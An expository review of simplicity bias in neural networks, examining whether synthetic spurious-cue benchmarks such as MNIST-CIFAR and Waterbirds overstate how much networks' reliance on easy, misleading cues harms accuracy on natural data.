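# Whether synthetic spurious-cue benchmarks overstate the harm of simplicity bias on natural data

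## Simplicity bias, spurious cues and three ways harm could be overstated

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to fit simple predictive patterns before complex ones, or instead of them. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes a network's weights in small steps, each meant to lower the error on the training examples. Many researchers credit the bias with a benefit, because a large network could memorize its training examples one by one but usually finds a simpler rule that also works on new ones. Around 2020, several groups began to describe a harm as well. A network may rely on an easy pattern that merely accompanies the right answer, and fail on examples where the pattern is missing or accompanies a different answer. Much of the evidence for this harm comes from datasets in which researchers inserted the easy pattern themselves,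 and it is unclear how much of it carries over to natural data. Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, point out that many studies of the bias use simple models or synthetic tasks, and that how much simplicity bias is needed varies from task to task.

Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures, illustrates most of the terms used here. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by combining bird photographs from one collection with backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land; only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The bird is the core feature, the pattern that defines the label. The background is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in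 the training data, but not reliably in the data the model will be used on. It is also a planted cue because Sagawa and colleagues chose how often it matches the bird.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on these pictures by empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary method, which looks for the weights θ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

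Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. This average does not distinguish a bird from its background. More generally, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains that ordinary training does not stop a model from using only spurious cues.

The network's accuracy was 97.3% on in-distribution (ID) data, meaning new images from the same distribution as the training data. Sagawa and colleagues then divided the images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network did worst, was 60.0%, while random guessing would give 50%. The network made no mistakes on the training images in any group, so it had fitted the exceptions, but in a way that did not carry over to new images. The 97.3% figure is a poor guide to how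 the network would do on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different distribution, such as a test set with many more waterbirds on land.

### What counts as simple

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) criticizes earlier work for leaving "simple" vague. It defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best accuracy the feature allows. Suppose examples are laid out along a line by their value on one feature. If all the positive examples fall to the right and all the negative ones to the left, a single cut separates them. If the two classes alternate in five bands, it takes four cuts. This definition is exact, but it only works on data built for the purpose. Nobody can count the pieces in "the shape of a bird", and even in MNIST-CIFAR, the same group's dataset of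 handwritten digits joined to photographs, the ranking of digits as simpler than photographs rests on analogy.

Description length is a more general measure. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learner as choosing the predictor p with the smallest total cost

L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, N the number of training examples, and D(p) the average number of extra bits per label that its errors cost. With small N the first term dominates and a crude rule wins. With large N accuracy pays for complexity. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a background rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.2 bits per image, while a bird rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes none. The learner should switch from background to bird at 5,000 images. Marty and colleagues tested predictions of this kind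 on colored digits, and the dataset sizes at which real networks switched features correlated with the predicted ones at 0.976. They estimate L(p) by adding up the excess loss a network incurs while its training set is still too small, so on this measure a simple rule is one that a network can learn from few examples.

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, look directly at how early a network picks up a pattern, using prediction depth. At each layer, they label an image according to the training images most similar to it at that layer. The prediction depth is the layer after which this label stops changing. In the network they used, the mean depth was 2.2 for telling two handwritten digits apart and 6.8 for telling airplanes from automobiles. The result depends on the network's design. For example, an ordinary fully connected network can easily use a white patch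 whose position gives away the label, but a network designed to discard position cannot.

These measures can disagree. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added to each handwritten digit a single lit pixel whose location gave away the class. A linear rule can read that pixel, so the cue is as simple as possible when measured by the count of pieces. Yet stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which learns features roughly in order of strength, favored the digit when the pixel was faint and the pixel only when it was bright. Order of learning is probably the measure to use when judging harm.

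### Simple cues and spurious cues

Simplicity describes how hard a pattern is to learn. Spuriousness describes whether it will keep predicting the label. Neither settles the other, and all four combinations exist:

- Simple and spurious: the water behind a waterbird. Shah and colleagues give the example of telling white swans from bears by color, which works until a polar bear turns up.
- Simple and reliable: color, when the task is to name the color.
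- Complex and reliable: the shape of the swan, or of the bird in Waterbirds.
- Complex and spurious: a number in the corner of each image that is composite whenever the label is "even" and prime whenever it is "odd", an illustration from Murali and colleagues. Learning to recognize primes is much harder than the task itself.

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) shows that the harm from a spurious cue depends on whether the cue is easier to learn than the target. Nam and colleagues colored handwritten digits so that digit and color nearly always went together, then tested networks on images where the two were unrelated. Networks trained to name the digit scored 50.34%, against 96.41% for networks trained on data without the correlation. When color was the target and the digit was the spurious cue, the score was 99.97%, against 100.0% without the correlation. Murali and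 colleagues found the same pattern with images made of two joined halves. When the core half showed a coat or a dress and the spurious half showed an airplane or an automobile, accuracy on the core half alone was 98.95%. When the spurious half was an easy handwritten digit, accuracy fell to 50.75%, which is chance level.

Murali and colleagues take this to mean that spurious cues hurt only when they are easier to learn than the core feature. That seems right for their data but may not hold at every scale. Marty and colleagues also gave their digits watermarks that revealed which source an image came from. The watermarks were highly predictive but complex, because using them meant memorizing many arbitrary patterns. The networks relied on the digit when they had moderate amounts of data, but switched to the watermark when they had more. Until then, simplicity bias had protected them from the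 spurious cue. It also did so in the lit-pixel experiment when the pixel was faint. There, SGD reached higher accuracy on plain digits than Muon, a newer training method that learns strong and weak features at the same rate. The advantage reversed as the pixel grew brighter.

Some definitions hide the distinction. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the target rule on the training data and is shorter than it, which makes every shortcut simple by definition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts only by their results, as rules that work on ID tests and fail on OOD ones. Definitions of "spurious" vary as well. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), a core cue is part of the object, as fur is part of an otter, and a spurious cue is anything not essential to it. By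 that standard, a river behind the otter is spurious even if it never leads to a mistake. Researchers still dispute whether a cue that helps on average should be called spurious.

### The argument for harm

The case that simplicity bias does damage in practice needs four premises.

1. When several cues predict the label, a network relies on the simplest.
2. The simplest cue is often spurious.
3. The link between that cue and the label breaks in the data where people use the network.
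4. The network has not learned the core feature well enough for it to take over.

Support for the preference for simple cues is strong, at least in controlled settings. Shah and colleagues proved a version of it for a small network and data with two sufficient features, one separable by a single cut and the other needing two: training puts nearly all the useful weight on the former. But the preference has conditions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives one for a linear model,

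βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

where βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the correlation strength, the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label. At α = 0.95 the cue wins if it is about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. At α = 0.6 it has to be five times as strong.

The claim that the simplest cue is often spurious has much less support. Shah and colleagues write that they "hypothesize that spurious features are *simple*", and they present the broader applicability of their results as conjecture. Even if the hypothesis is true, most simple cues could still be reliable. The argument depends on the proportion of simple cues that are spurious, which cannot be estimated from a dataset with one planted cue.

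Spurious cues certainly do sometimes fail in use. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image-labeling service on photographs of cows. The service recognized a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but its top labels for cows on a beach included "Water" and "Seashore" and no cow. The association between cows and grass occurred naturally and was not added by researchers. These few pictures were chosen to make a point, so they show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

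Shah and colleagues found networks whose outputs did not change when they scrambled the complex core feature. *Complexity Matters* (2024) describes a milder effect, in which a simpler or more strongly correlated spurious cue slows the learning of the core feature, and separate parts of the network come to handle each. The paper links this to the success of last-layer retraining. That method refits only the final linear layer, on data where the spurious correlation is broken, so it could not help if the core feature were missing from the network's fixed features.

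### What a benchmark could overstate

Suppose that a share q of the test examples have a cue that conflicts with the label. Then

accuracy = (1 − q) · A_agree + q · A_conflict

where the two A terms are the network's accuracies on examples where the cue agrees with the label and where it conflicts. The colored digits show how much rides on q. In the run that scored 50.34%, digit and color disagreed in 1% of the training images. The test set contained every pairing of ten digits and ten colors equally often, so they disagreed in 90% of it. Nam and colleagues report 44.83% accuracy on the conflicting images, which implies nearly 100% on the rest. The same network would therefore score about 99.4% at the training proportions, and about 94.5% if conflicts rose to a tenth of the data.

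A benchmark could overstate how often simple cues fail in the shifts that actually occur. Experimenters choose to make conflict jump from 1% to 90%, and natural shifts may rarely come near that. Checking this requires data on natural shifts.

A synthetic benchmark could also overstate the size of the loss, the gap between A_agree and A_conflict. Planted cues tend to be clean, and they often match the label almost perfectly in training. A network trained on messier cues may rely on each of them less and lose less accuracy when one fails. Worst-group accuracy is relevant to the size of the loss, but it doesn't measure how often the worst group will occur in use.

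Finally, a benchmark could overstate suppression, the degree to which the core feature is absent from what the network has learned. Two networks can both score 60% on waterbirds over land, one because it barely represents the bird and the other because it gives the background too much weight despite representing the bird well. Last-layer retraining can repair the second network with little compute, but the first needs new training and perhaps different data.

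A benchmark may be accurate on one of these counts and very inaccurate on another. For instance, MNIST-CIFAR might correctly represent suppression in the rare natural dataset that has a perfect simple cue, without showing how rare such datasets are.

### The opposite worry

Natural benchmarks may instead understate the harm. On many of them, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line, and some researchers take this as a sign that harmful spurious cues are rare. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues argue that the pattern is an artifact of test sets that leave out the harmful shifts. *Spawrious* (2023) gives the example of FMoW, a satellite image benchmark whose test images are several years newer than its training images but do not reverse the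 spurious correlations from training. According to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), averages can also conceal coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the test data, in which the usual relation between ID and OOD accuracy does not hold.

Simplicity bias may cause some of its harm without any spurious cue. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can widen accuracy gaps between groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group is harder for the network to learn. Planting a cue in the training data, or reversing it at test time, would not detect this effect.

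## What the concatenated-image experiments show

Much of the evidence that networks rely on the simplest cue and ignore the others comes from Shah and colleagues. They wanted data in which they knew which features predict the label, how well each one predicts it, and how complex each one is. No natural dataset comes with that information, so they built their own datasets, first from lists of numbers and then from images.

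### Features made of blocks

In the number datasets, every number is one feature. Shah and colleagues generated the features with three recipes, which they call blocks:

- In a linear block, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1, and negative examples have values between −1 and −0.1. One cut at zero separates the classes.
- In a noisy linear block, a share p of the examples have values between −0.1 and 0.1 that are unrelated to the label. One cut is still the best rule, but it is right only half the time on those examples, so its accuracy is 1 − p/2.
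- In a k-slab block, positive and negative examples alternate in k bands. Perfect accuracy takes k − 1 cuts, which means four for a 5-slab and six for a 7-slab.

Under the group's definition, a feature is simpler if it takes fewer cuts to separate the classes. A typical dataset has one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, and each of the 50 predicts the label perfectly alone. A network would be most robust if it used them all, because a disturbance would then have to alter many features to change the prediction.

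The trained networks used only the linear feature. This was true of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and of a wide network with 249 slab features available. Changing the optimizer from SGD to Adam or RMSProp made no difference. The networks were able to learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy using slabs with the same number of training examples when Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature.

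### The randomization test and MNIST-CIFAR

To find out which features a network uses, the group scrambles some of them and watches what happens to its output:

1. Measure the trained network's accuracy and AUC on ordinary test examples. AUC summarizes how well the network's scores rank positive examples above negative ones. Here 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.
2. In each test example, replace one feature with the same feature from another example picked at random. Leave the label and everything else alone. The new value is a perfectly normal one, but it no longer carries any information about the label.
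3. Measure again. If AUC falls to 0.5, the network depended entirely on the feature just replaced.
4. Restore that feature and replace all the others instead. If neither the AUC nor the raw scores change, the network ignores those other features.

Scrambling the slabs did not move the raw scores for the two classes closer together. This is a stricter test than accuracy, because a network that gave the slabs a little weight might still predict the right class after scrambling, but its scores would be closer.

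MNIST-CIFAR applies the same idea to images. Each image has a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small color photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class a zero sits above an automobile, and in the other a one sits above a truck. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images and tested them on 10,000. Scrambling the digit lowered AUC from 1.0 to about 0.5. Scrambling the photograph left AUC at 1.0 and the scores essentially unchanged, so a network was just as confident about a zero above a truck as about a zero above an automobile. Yet the photographs were informative enough for one of the four networks, GoogLeNet, to reach 95.4% accuracy on them alone. The results were the same with the digits one and four, and with airplanes and ships.

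Other groups have found the same thing, which leaves little room to doubt the basic result on MNIST-CIFAR. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports 0% worst-group accuracy on similar datasets. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a small fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR. Replacing the digit in every test image with one from the other class raised the error rate to nearly 100%, while replacing the photographs instead did not change it.

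### Why training stops at the simple feature

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem showing how this can happen in a network with one hidden layer. The data have one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many features of pure noise. The linear feature is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The slab feature is 0 for negative examples and either +1 or −1, with equal chance, for positive ones. Either feature alone is enough to classify every example.

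At every step of training, the linear feature pushes the weights in the same direction. After t steps of size η, in a network with k hidden units, the weight on the linear feature and the network's margin on each example are approximately

|w₁| ≈ ηt / (2√k)  and  y · f(x) ≈ ηt / 4

where y is the label and f(x) the network's score. The slab feature gets almost no push. Its +1 and −1 values pull in opposite directions and nearly cancel, and what remains is proportional to the slab weight itself, which starts close to zero. The loss function used in the proof stops penalizing an example once its margin reaches 1. That happens after about 4/η steps, when the slab weight has barely moved.

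By the theorem, with enough data and small random starting weights, training very probably produces a network that is almost always right on new examples and puts almost no weight on the slab. The weight on the linear feature is larger than the weight on the slab by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of features. A large network could use both the linear feature and the slab, but learning the linear feature removes most of the training error before the weight on the slab grows much.

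The slab is close to a worst case for the complex feature, though. Its average value is the same in both classes, so a straight cut through the middle does no better than chance, and the early steps of training get no signal from it. A complex feature in a photograph probably has at least a weak linear correlation with the class. The theorem does not cover how much that correlation would help a network learn the feature early in training.

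In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) criticize earlier proofs for covering only "very specialized" datasets. They extend the result to features with many different distributions, provided that exactly one feature is linearly separable and the features are independent of one another within each class. Under these conditions, an infinitely wide network whose training converges depends only on the separable feature, however many others there are. Randomly pairing digits and photographs within each class makes the features independent in this way, but independence doesn't describe real birds well, because their color, size and habitat are correlated even within a species.

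They also looked for the effect in natural photographs by training a one-hidden-layer network on Imagenette, a ten-class image collection, using 2,048 features from a frozen, pretrained model. Accuracy was 79.52%. It fell only to 75.89% when they scrambled everything except ten directions in the feature space, but to 9.33%, about chance, when they scrambled those ten. A second network, trained on what was left after removing these directions, could still classify the images well, so the first had left useful information unused. But telling ten classes apart takes about ten directions, and the experiment does not show that these correspond to anything simple or spurious rather than to the objects themselves, which they may well describe.

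### A simple feature that is right 95% of the time

Shah and colleagues tested whether networks ignore complex features only because the simple one leaves no errors to correct. They made the linear feature noisy, setting p to 0.1 so that the best cut was right 95% of the time, and added forty-nine 7-slab features that were each right 100% of the time. A network could remove all its errors by switching to any one of the slab features.

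None of the networks switched away from the noisy feature. The experiments covered six network sizes and, for each, 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, with up to 10 million training updates. The best networks had test accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9%. Scrambling the noisy feature lowered their accuracy to about 50%, so they were still using only that feature. When the noisy feature was removed, networks trained on the same number of examples reached about 100%.

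Memorization explains part of this. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above the 95% possible with the noisy feature alone, so the networks had memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning a slab that would have classified them correctly. In another run, the training set was small enough to cause overfitting and the simple feature was right only 75% of the time, but the networks still relied on it alone.

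This experiment is the strongest reply to the view that extreme simplicity bias needs a perfect cue. The harm also required no distribution shift, since the networks lost five points of accuracy on data just like their training data. However, the experiment used synthetic vectors, not images, and 7-slabs are unusually awkward features. Shah and colleagues note that slabs belong to a family of periodic patterns that gradient descent cannot learn when the number of bands is large, although it learns 5-slabs and 7-slabs quickly on their own. A photograph of a truck may not behave like a 7-slab.

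### Traces of the ignored half

A network's internal activations may still contain information about the photograph even when its output doesn't depend on the photograph. Researchers test for this by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the photograph's class from the activations. The probe's accuracy shows how completely the network has suppressed information about the photograph.

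*Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) reports that in an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, the photograph is partly decodable in the earlier layers but suppressed in the later ones. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, measured what remains in the last layer. They trained a network on all ten classes of digits and photographs, always pairing each digit with the same class of photograph. At intervals during training, they froze the network and fitted a probe to its last-layer features, using images in which digit and photograph were unrelated.

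The probe identified the digit about 99% of the time. For the photograph it peaked at about 45%, where chance is 10% and a network trained on the photographs alone gets about 90%. So the last layer held a little under half of the attainable accuracy above chance:

(45 − 10) / (90 − 10) ≈ 0.44

Later in training, the figure dropped by about 8 points when the probe had a mild penalty on large coefficients. Without the penalty it did not drop, so the information was still there, but it was so faint that the coefficients had to be about 50 times larger.

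This fits the theory in the same paper. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that in a two-layer network with small starting weights, the neurons that matter align early in training with a few directions set by the data, while the other neurons stay small. For one family of datasets, and assuming that a four-neuron version of the network converges as it did in their simulations, the simple features keep growing until the others, though still present, hardly matter by comparison.

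Yunis examined the top singular vectors of the weight matrices, which are the input directions each layer amplifies most. In the first layer of an ordinarily trained network, the top two directions detected digits and had little signal in the photograph half. Yunis then trained new networks in rounds, preventing the layers from using the top three directions from every previous round. The networks relied on the photographs only after many rounds, by which point exchanging the photographs produced error rates above 70%. A probe on the middle layers distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy in early rounds and 69.3% in late ones, compared with 50% for chance. The uncertainty on the second figure is 3.9 points, nearly as large as the difference, and Yunis warns that the size of the probe probably inflated both numbers.

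In all of these studies, ordinary training produces outputs that depend on the digit, yet a probe can guess the photograph's class better than chance. The studies differ on where this information about the photograph comes from and what happens to it. The feature-sieve experiments suggest that early layers pick it up and later layers discard it. Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute much of it to the random starting weights, and suggest that features learned for digits may also happen to be somewhat better than random ones for photographs. If so, a probe accuracy of 45% does not mean the network learned anything about cars. Yunis's results also point to a feature that the network never properly learned, since it emerged only after new training with the digit directions blocked. The networks and tasks are too different to settle the matter, but in none of these experiments did the network fully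 learn the photograph and simply give the digit more weight, so suppression on MNIST-CIFAR appears to be real, though not quite complete.

### What might not carry over

Shah and colleagues call the wider claim a conjecture, and write in their introduction that their conclusions "*could* be justifiable more broadly" (italics in the original). Later they write, less cautiously, that extreme simplicity bias easily explains why small changes in the data can ruin a network's performance. That explanation requires spurious features to be simple, which none of their experiments tests.

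The large gap in complexity between a digit and a photograph is one of several design choices in MNIST-CIFAR that could limit how far the result generalizes. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) used a smaller gap, with a colored patch as the simple cue and the task of telling a handwritten zero from a one or a two. When the patch had the wrong color, a network trained with SGD still got 66.6% right, and one trained with Adam got 86%. A network that used only the patch would have got 0%. The choice of optimizer mattered here, although it made no difference with the slabs. Similarly, Dragutinović and colleagues found that a network trained with Muon learned digits alongside a bright planted pixel, but in Yunis's experiments a network trained with Muon did not learn the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR. A large enough gap may outweigh the effect of the optimizer.

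The photograph is also fully redundant, adding no information about the label once the digit is known. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a version in which the digit only narrows the label down to a group of classes, and the photograph is needed to identify the class within that group. Networks then did use the photographs, with an average accuracy of 93.65% within the groups, so they can learn from the photographs when the task requires it. In the noisy-linear experiment, by contrast, networks ignored the slabs even though the slabs were not redundant. The result with photographs seems the better guide to natural images, though this is unclear.

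The two features also occupy separate regions of the image. A network can ignore the lower half of a domino by giving it no weight, whereas the color and outline of a bird come from the same pixels. This difference might make suppression weaker in real photographs, but separation can't be the only cause. Networks also did badly on the colored digits that Nam and colleagues used when color and shape conflicted, even though the two features overlap in those images.

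The networks in the slab experiments mostly started from random weights, while many image models in use start from pretrained ones. Shah and colleagues found that pretraining on the complex feature helped but didn't remove the bias. They took a network that already classified perfectly using 7-slabs, the complex feature, and trained it on data that also had a linear feature. The network kept some reliance on the slabs but also began using the linear feature. When pretrained weights made up half or less of a mix with random weights, the network ended up using only the linear feature.

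The randomization test deliberately breaks the match between digit and photograph. Scrambling two equally common classes makes the two conflict in half of the test images, and Yunis's exchange makes them conflict in every image. The test measures very well what a network relies on, but it does not measure how often such conflicts occur in use.

The digit in MNIST-CIFAR matches the label in every training image, so a network that has learned the digits makes no training errors and has almost nothing more to gain from the photographs. If the match were 99%, the digit would not match the label in 500 of the 50,000 images, and the network could fit those only by learning about cars and trucks or by memorizing them one at a time. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* includes datasets of this kind, with correlations of 99% and 95%.

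## How the result depends on the reliability of the planted cue

Networks trained with a cue that matches the label in 99% of training images can differ greatly from networks trained with a cue that always matches it. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using domino images in which they varied the correlation between cue and label. The top half of each image shows a handwritten zero or one, which is the spurious cue. The bottom half defines the label and shows a handwritten seven or nine in one dataset (MNIST-MNIST), a coat or a dress in another (MNIST-Fashion), and a car or a truck in the third (MNIST-CIFAR). The top digit agreed with the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images. In the test images, all combinations of top and bottom were equally common.

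The group trained a small image network from random starting weights on each version and measured three things:

- Worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test images, where the worst groups are those in which the two halves conflict.
- Core-only accuracy, which is worst-group accuracy after replacing the digit with a black rectangle, so that the cue is absent instead of misleading.
- Decoded accuracy, which is the worst-group accuracy of a probe fitted to the network's final features on images in which the halves are unrelated.

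Core-only accuracy is flawed because a network may still base its answer on the empty top half. A one has fewer white pixels than a zero, so the network may treat the empty half as a one. Decoded accuracy avoids this problem because the probe can ignore the top half.

With a perfect cue, worst-group accuracy was 0%, in line with the results of Shah and colleagues. When the cue was 99% or 95% reliable, the networks learned the core feature well. They did better on the ordinary test images and better still on the core-only ones, and decoded accuracy almost matched that of a network trained on the bottom halves alone, even for cars and trucks.

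With a perfect cue, decoding still worked well on two of the three pairs, MNIST-Fashion and MNIST-MNIST, and reached 99% on MNIST-MNIST. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a network's features retain the core feature if the correlation is below 100% or if the gap in complexity is less extreme than in MNIST-CIFAR.

The evidence for the claim about complexity is weaker than it looks. As a control, the group trained networks on the top digits alone, then fitted probes for the bottom halves, which those networks had never seen. The probes were 92.5% accurate on sevens and nines, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. Probes on networks trained on whole dominoes with a perfect cue did about as well as this control on clothing and vehicles, and clearly better only on sevens and nines. Training on coats and dresses may therefore have contributed nothing to the high decoded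 accuracy for them. When the cue was 99% or 95% reliable, decoding beat the control on all three datasets, which is good evidence that a few exceptions to the cue lead a network to learn the core feature.

The group also varied the correlation between color and label in colored digits with five classes, using a small convolutional network. The right-hand column gives the accuracy after retraining the last layer on balanced data.

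| Correlation strength | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | – |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

As the cue's reliability rises from 80% to 95%, ordinary worst-group accuracy halves, but the information in the features barely changes. At 99.5%, the network gets every image in its worst group wrong, yet a new last layer on the same features gets four out of five right. Unlike with MNIST-CIFAR, there is no sudden drop at 100%, perhaps because digit shapes are easy enough to decode from features that training has hardly adapted to them.

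### Birds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. As the correlation rose from 50% to 95% to 100%, worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% to 73.8% to 38.4%. When they tested the same networks on the same birds against plain gray, worst-group accuracy was between 93.7% and 94.7% for all three, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against gray. The networks could classify the birds, but misleading backgrounds caused them to make errors.

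The networks' raw score for a complete image was approximately the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. The networks therefore misclassify a waterbird on land whenever the background's contribution is larger than the bird's.

The group also reversed the task, so that the networks had to name the background and the bird became the spurious cue. Worst-group accuracy was 93.2%, 77.4% and 36.1% at the same three correlations, close to the original results. These networks had no marked preference for backgrounds over birds. This is hard to reconcile with Murali and colleagues' view that a spurious cue hurts only when it is easier to learn than the core feature. It also makes the accuracy lost on Waterbirds a doubtful measure of simplicity bias, since a strong correlation between two features of similar difficulty seems enough to cause the loss.

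### Refitting the last layer

A network of this kind computes its scores as

f(x) = W · φ(x) + b

where φ(x) stands for the features produced by all the layers but the last, and W and b are the weights of the last layer. Last-layer retraining replaces only W and b:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the original data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Collect a small dataset in which every group is the same size, so that the background no longer predicts the label.
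4. Fit a new linear classifier to the frozen features of these images, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. Repeat this on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

Retraining on about 500 images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious cue is gender, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. These figures are close to those of group DRO (91.4% and 88.9%), which trains the entire network to reduce the loss on its worst group and needs a group label for every training image. But retraining lowered average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, because the cues help as long as the correlation holds.

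Worst-group accuracy is a poor guide to what the features contain. Kirichenko and colleagues trained models on Waterbirds with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings, and got worst-group accuracies from 24.1% to 76.5%. After they refitted the last layer, the range was 88.0% to 93.1%. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared ERM with group DRO in the same way in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%, but with refitted last layers ERM scored 91.1% and group DRO 90%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, none of the specialized methods beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting. Most of the benefit of those methods therefore comes from weighting the features better rather than from learning better ones.

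The method depends on step 3. Some earlier studies reported that refitting helped even when the new data had the same imbalance as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training data and the refitting data. Refitting gave significant gains only when the refitting data were better balanced than the training data, and the results were similar to training the whole network at the improved ratio. Methods that appear not to need group labels obtain the balance indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to images that the original network got wrong. Good frozen features are of little practical use if nobody has noticed the cue and all the available data contain it at full strength.

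### ImageNet and the part played by pretraining

Kirichenko and colleagues then tried the method on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs with naturally occurring spurious cues. To test the effect of backgrounds, they used a subset with nine broad classes. With a last layer fitted to ordinary photographs, the network was about 92% accurate on objects cut out and placed on black, and 86% on objects placed on random backgrounds from other photographs. Refitting the last layer on images with random backgrounds improved both figures. Adding ordinary photographs to the refitting data also preserved most of the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

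Refitting did much less about texture. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the original network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting on images stripped of their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet itself from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training a whole network on the altered images gave 81.4%. The last layer thus accounts for only about a fifth of the difference:

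(34.0 − 21.4) / (81.4 − 21.4) = 0.21

On Waterbirds, the network has a good core feature but gives it too little weight. This finding does not hold for every natural cue, because the preference for texture seems to lie largely in the features.

Pretraining on ImageNet also complicates the Waterbirds result. The networks started from ImageNet weights, so they already had features for telling objects apart before they were exposed to any correlation between birds and backgrounds. The next table gives worst-group accuracy for features from different sources, with the last layer refitted.

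| Source of the features | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the benchmark's training data | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The benchmark's training data only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

Features not trained on Waterbirds did nearly as well as the best ones, while features learned from Waterbirds alone were close to useless. With fewer than 5,000 training images, the dataset is probably too small for a network to learn much about birds. The same doubt applies to another result, in which a network still got 89.9% after refitting, even with every conflicting image removed from the training data. Waterbirds can show that a pretrained network keeps its core feature through biased training, which is useful because many people use pretrained networks, but it is weak evidence that a network learns a core feature from biased data.

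CelebA is better evidence. A network trained on it from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of 39.8%, and refitting raised this to 85.0%. The dominoes results, where 1% of examples are exceptions to the cue, support the same conclusion, also without pretraining.

### Why a few exceptions matter

The compression account of Marty and colleagues, in which a learner minimizes the length of its rule plus the cost of its errors over N examples, L(p) + N · D(p), offers an explanation. For a learner that uses only a cue with correlation strength α, and knows how reliable it is, the average cost per label is

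H(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂ (1 − α)

This comes to 0.286 bits for a 95% cue, 0.081 bits for a 99% cue and nothing for a perfect one. Suppose that the core rule makes no errors but takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the cue. It pays for itself once N · H(α) exceeds 10,000:

| Correlation strength | Examples needed before the core rule pays off |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 35,000 |
| 99% | about 124,000 |
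| 100% | never |

The 10,000-bit figure is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it. Raising the cue's reliability from 95% to 99% multiplies the data needed to learn the core rule by about 3.5. At 100%, there is no reason to learn the core rule, however much data there is. On this account, a perfect cue is a special case, and results obtained with one are a poor guide to what happens at 99%.

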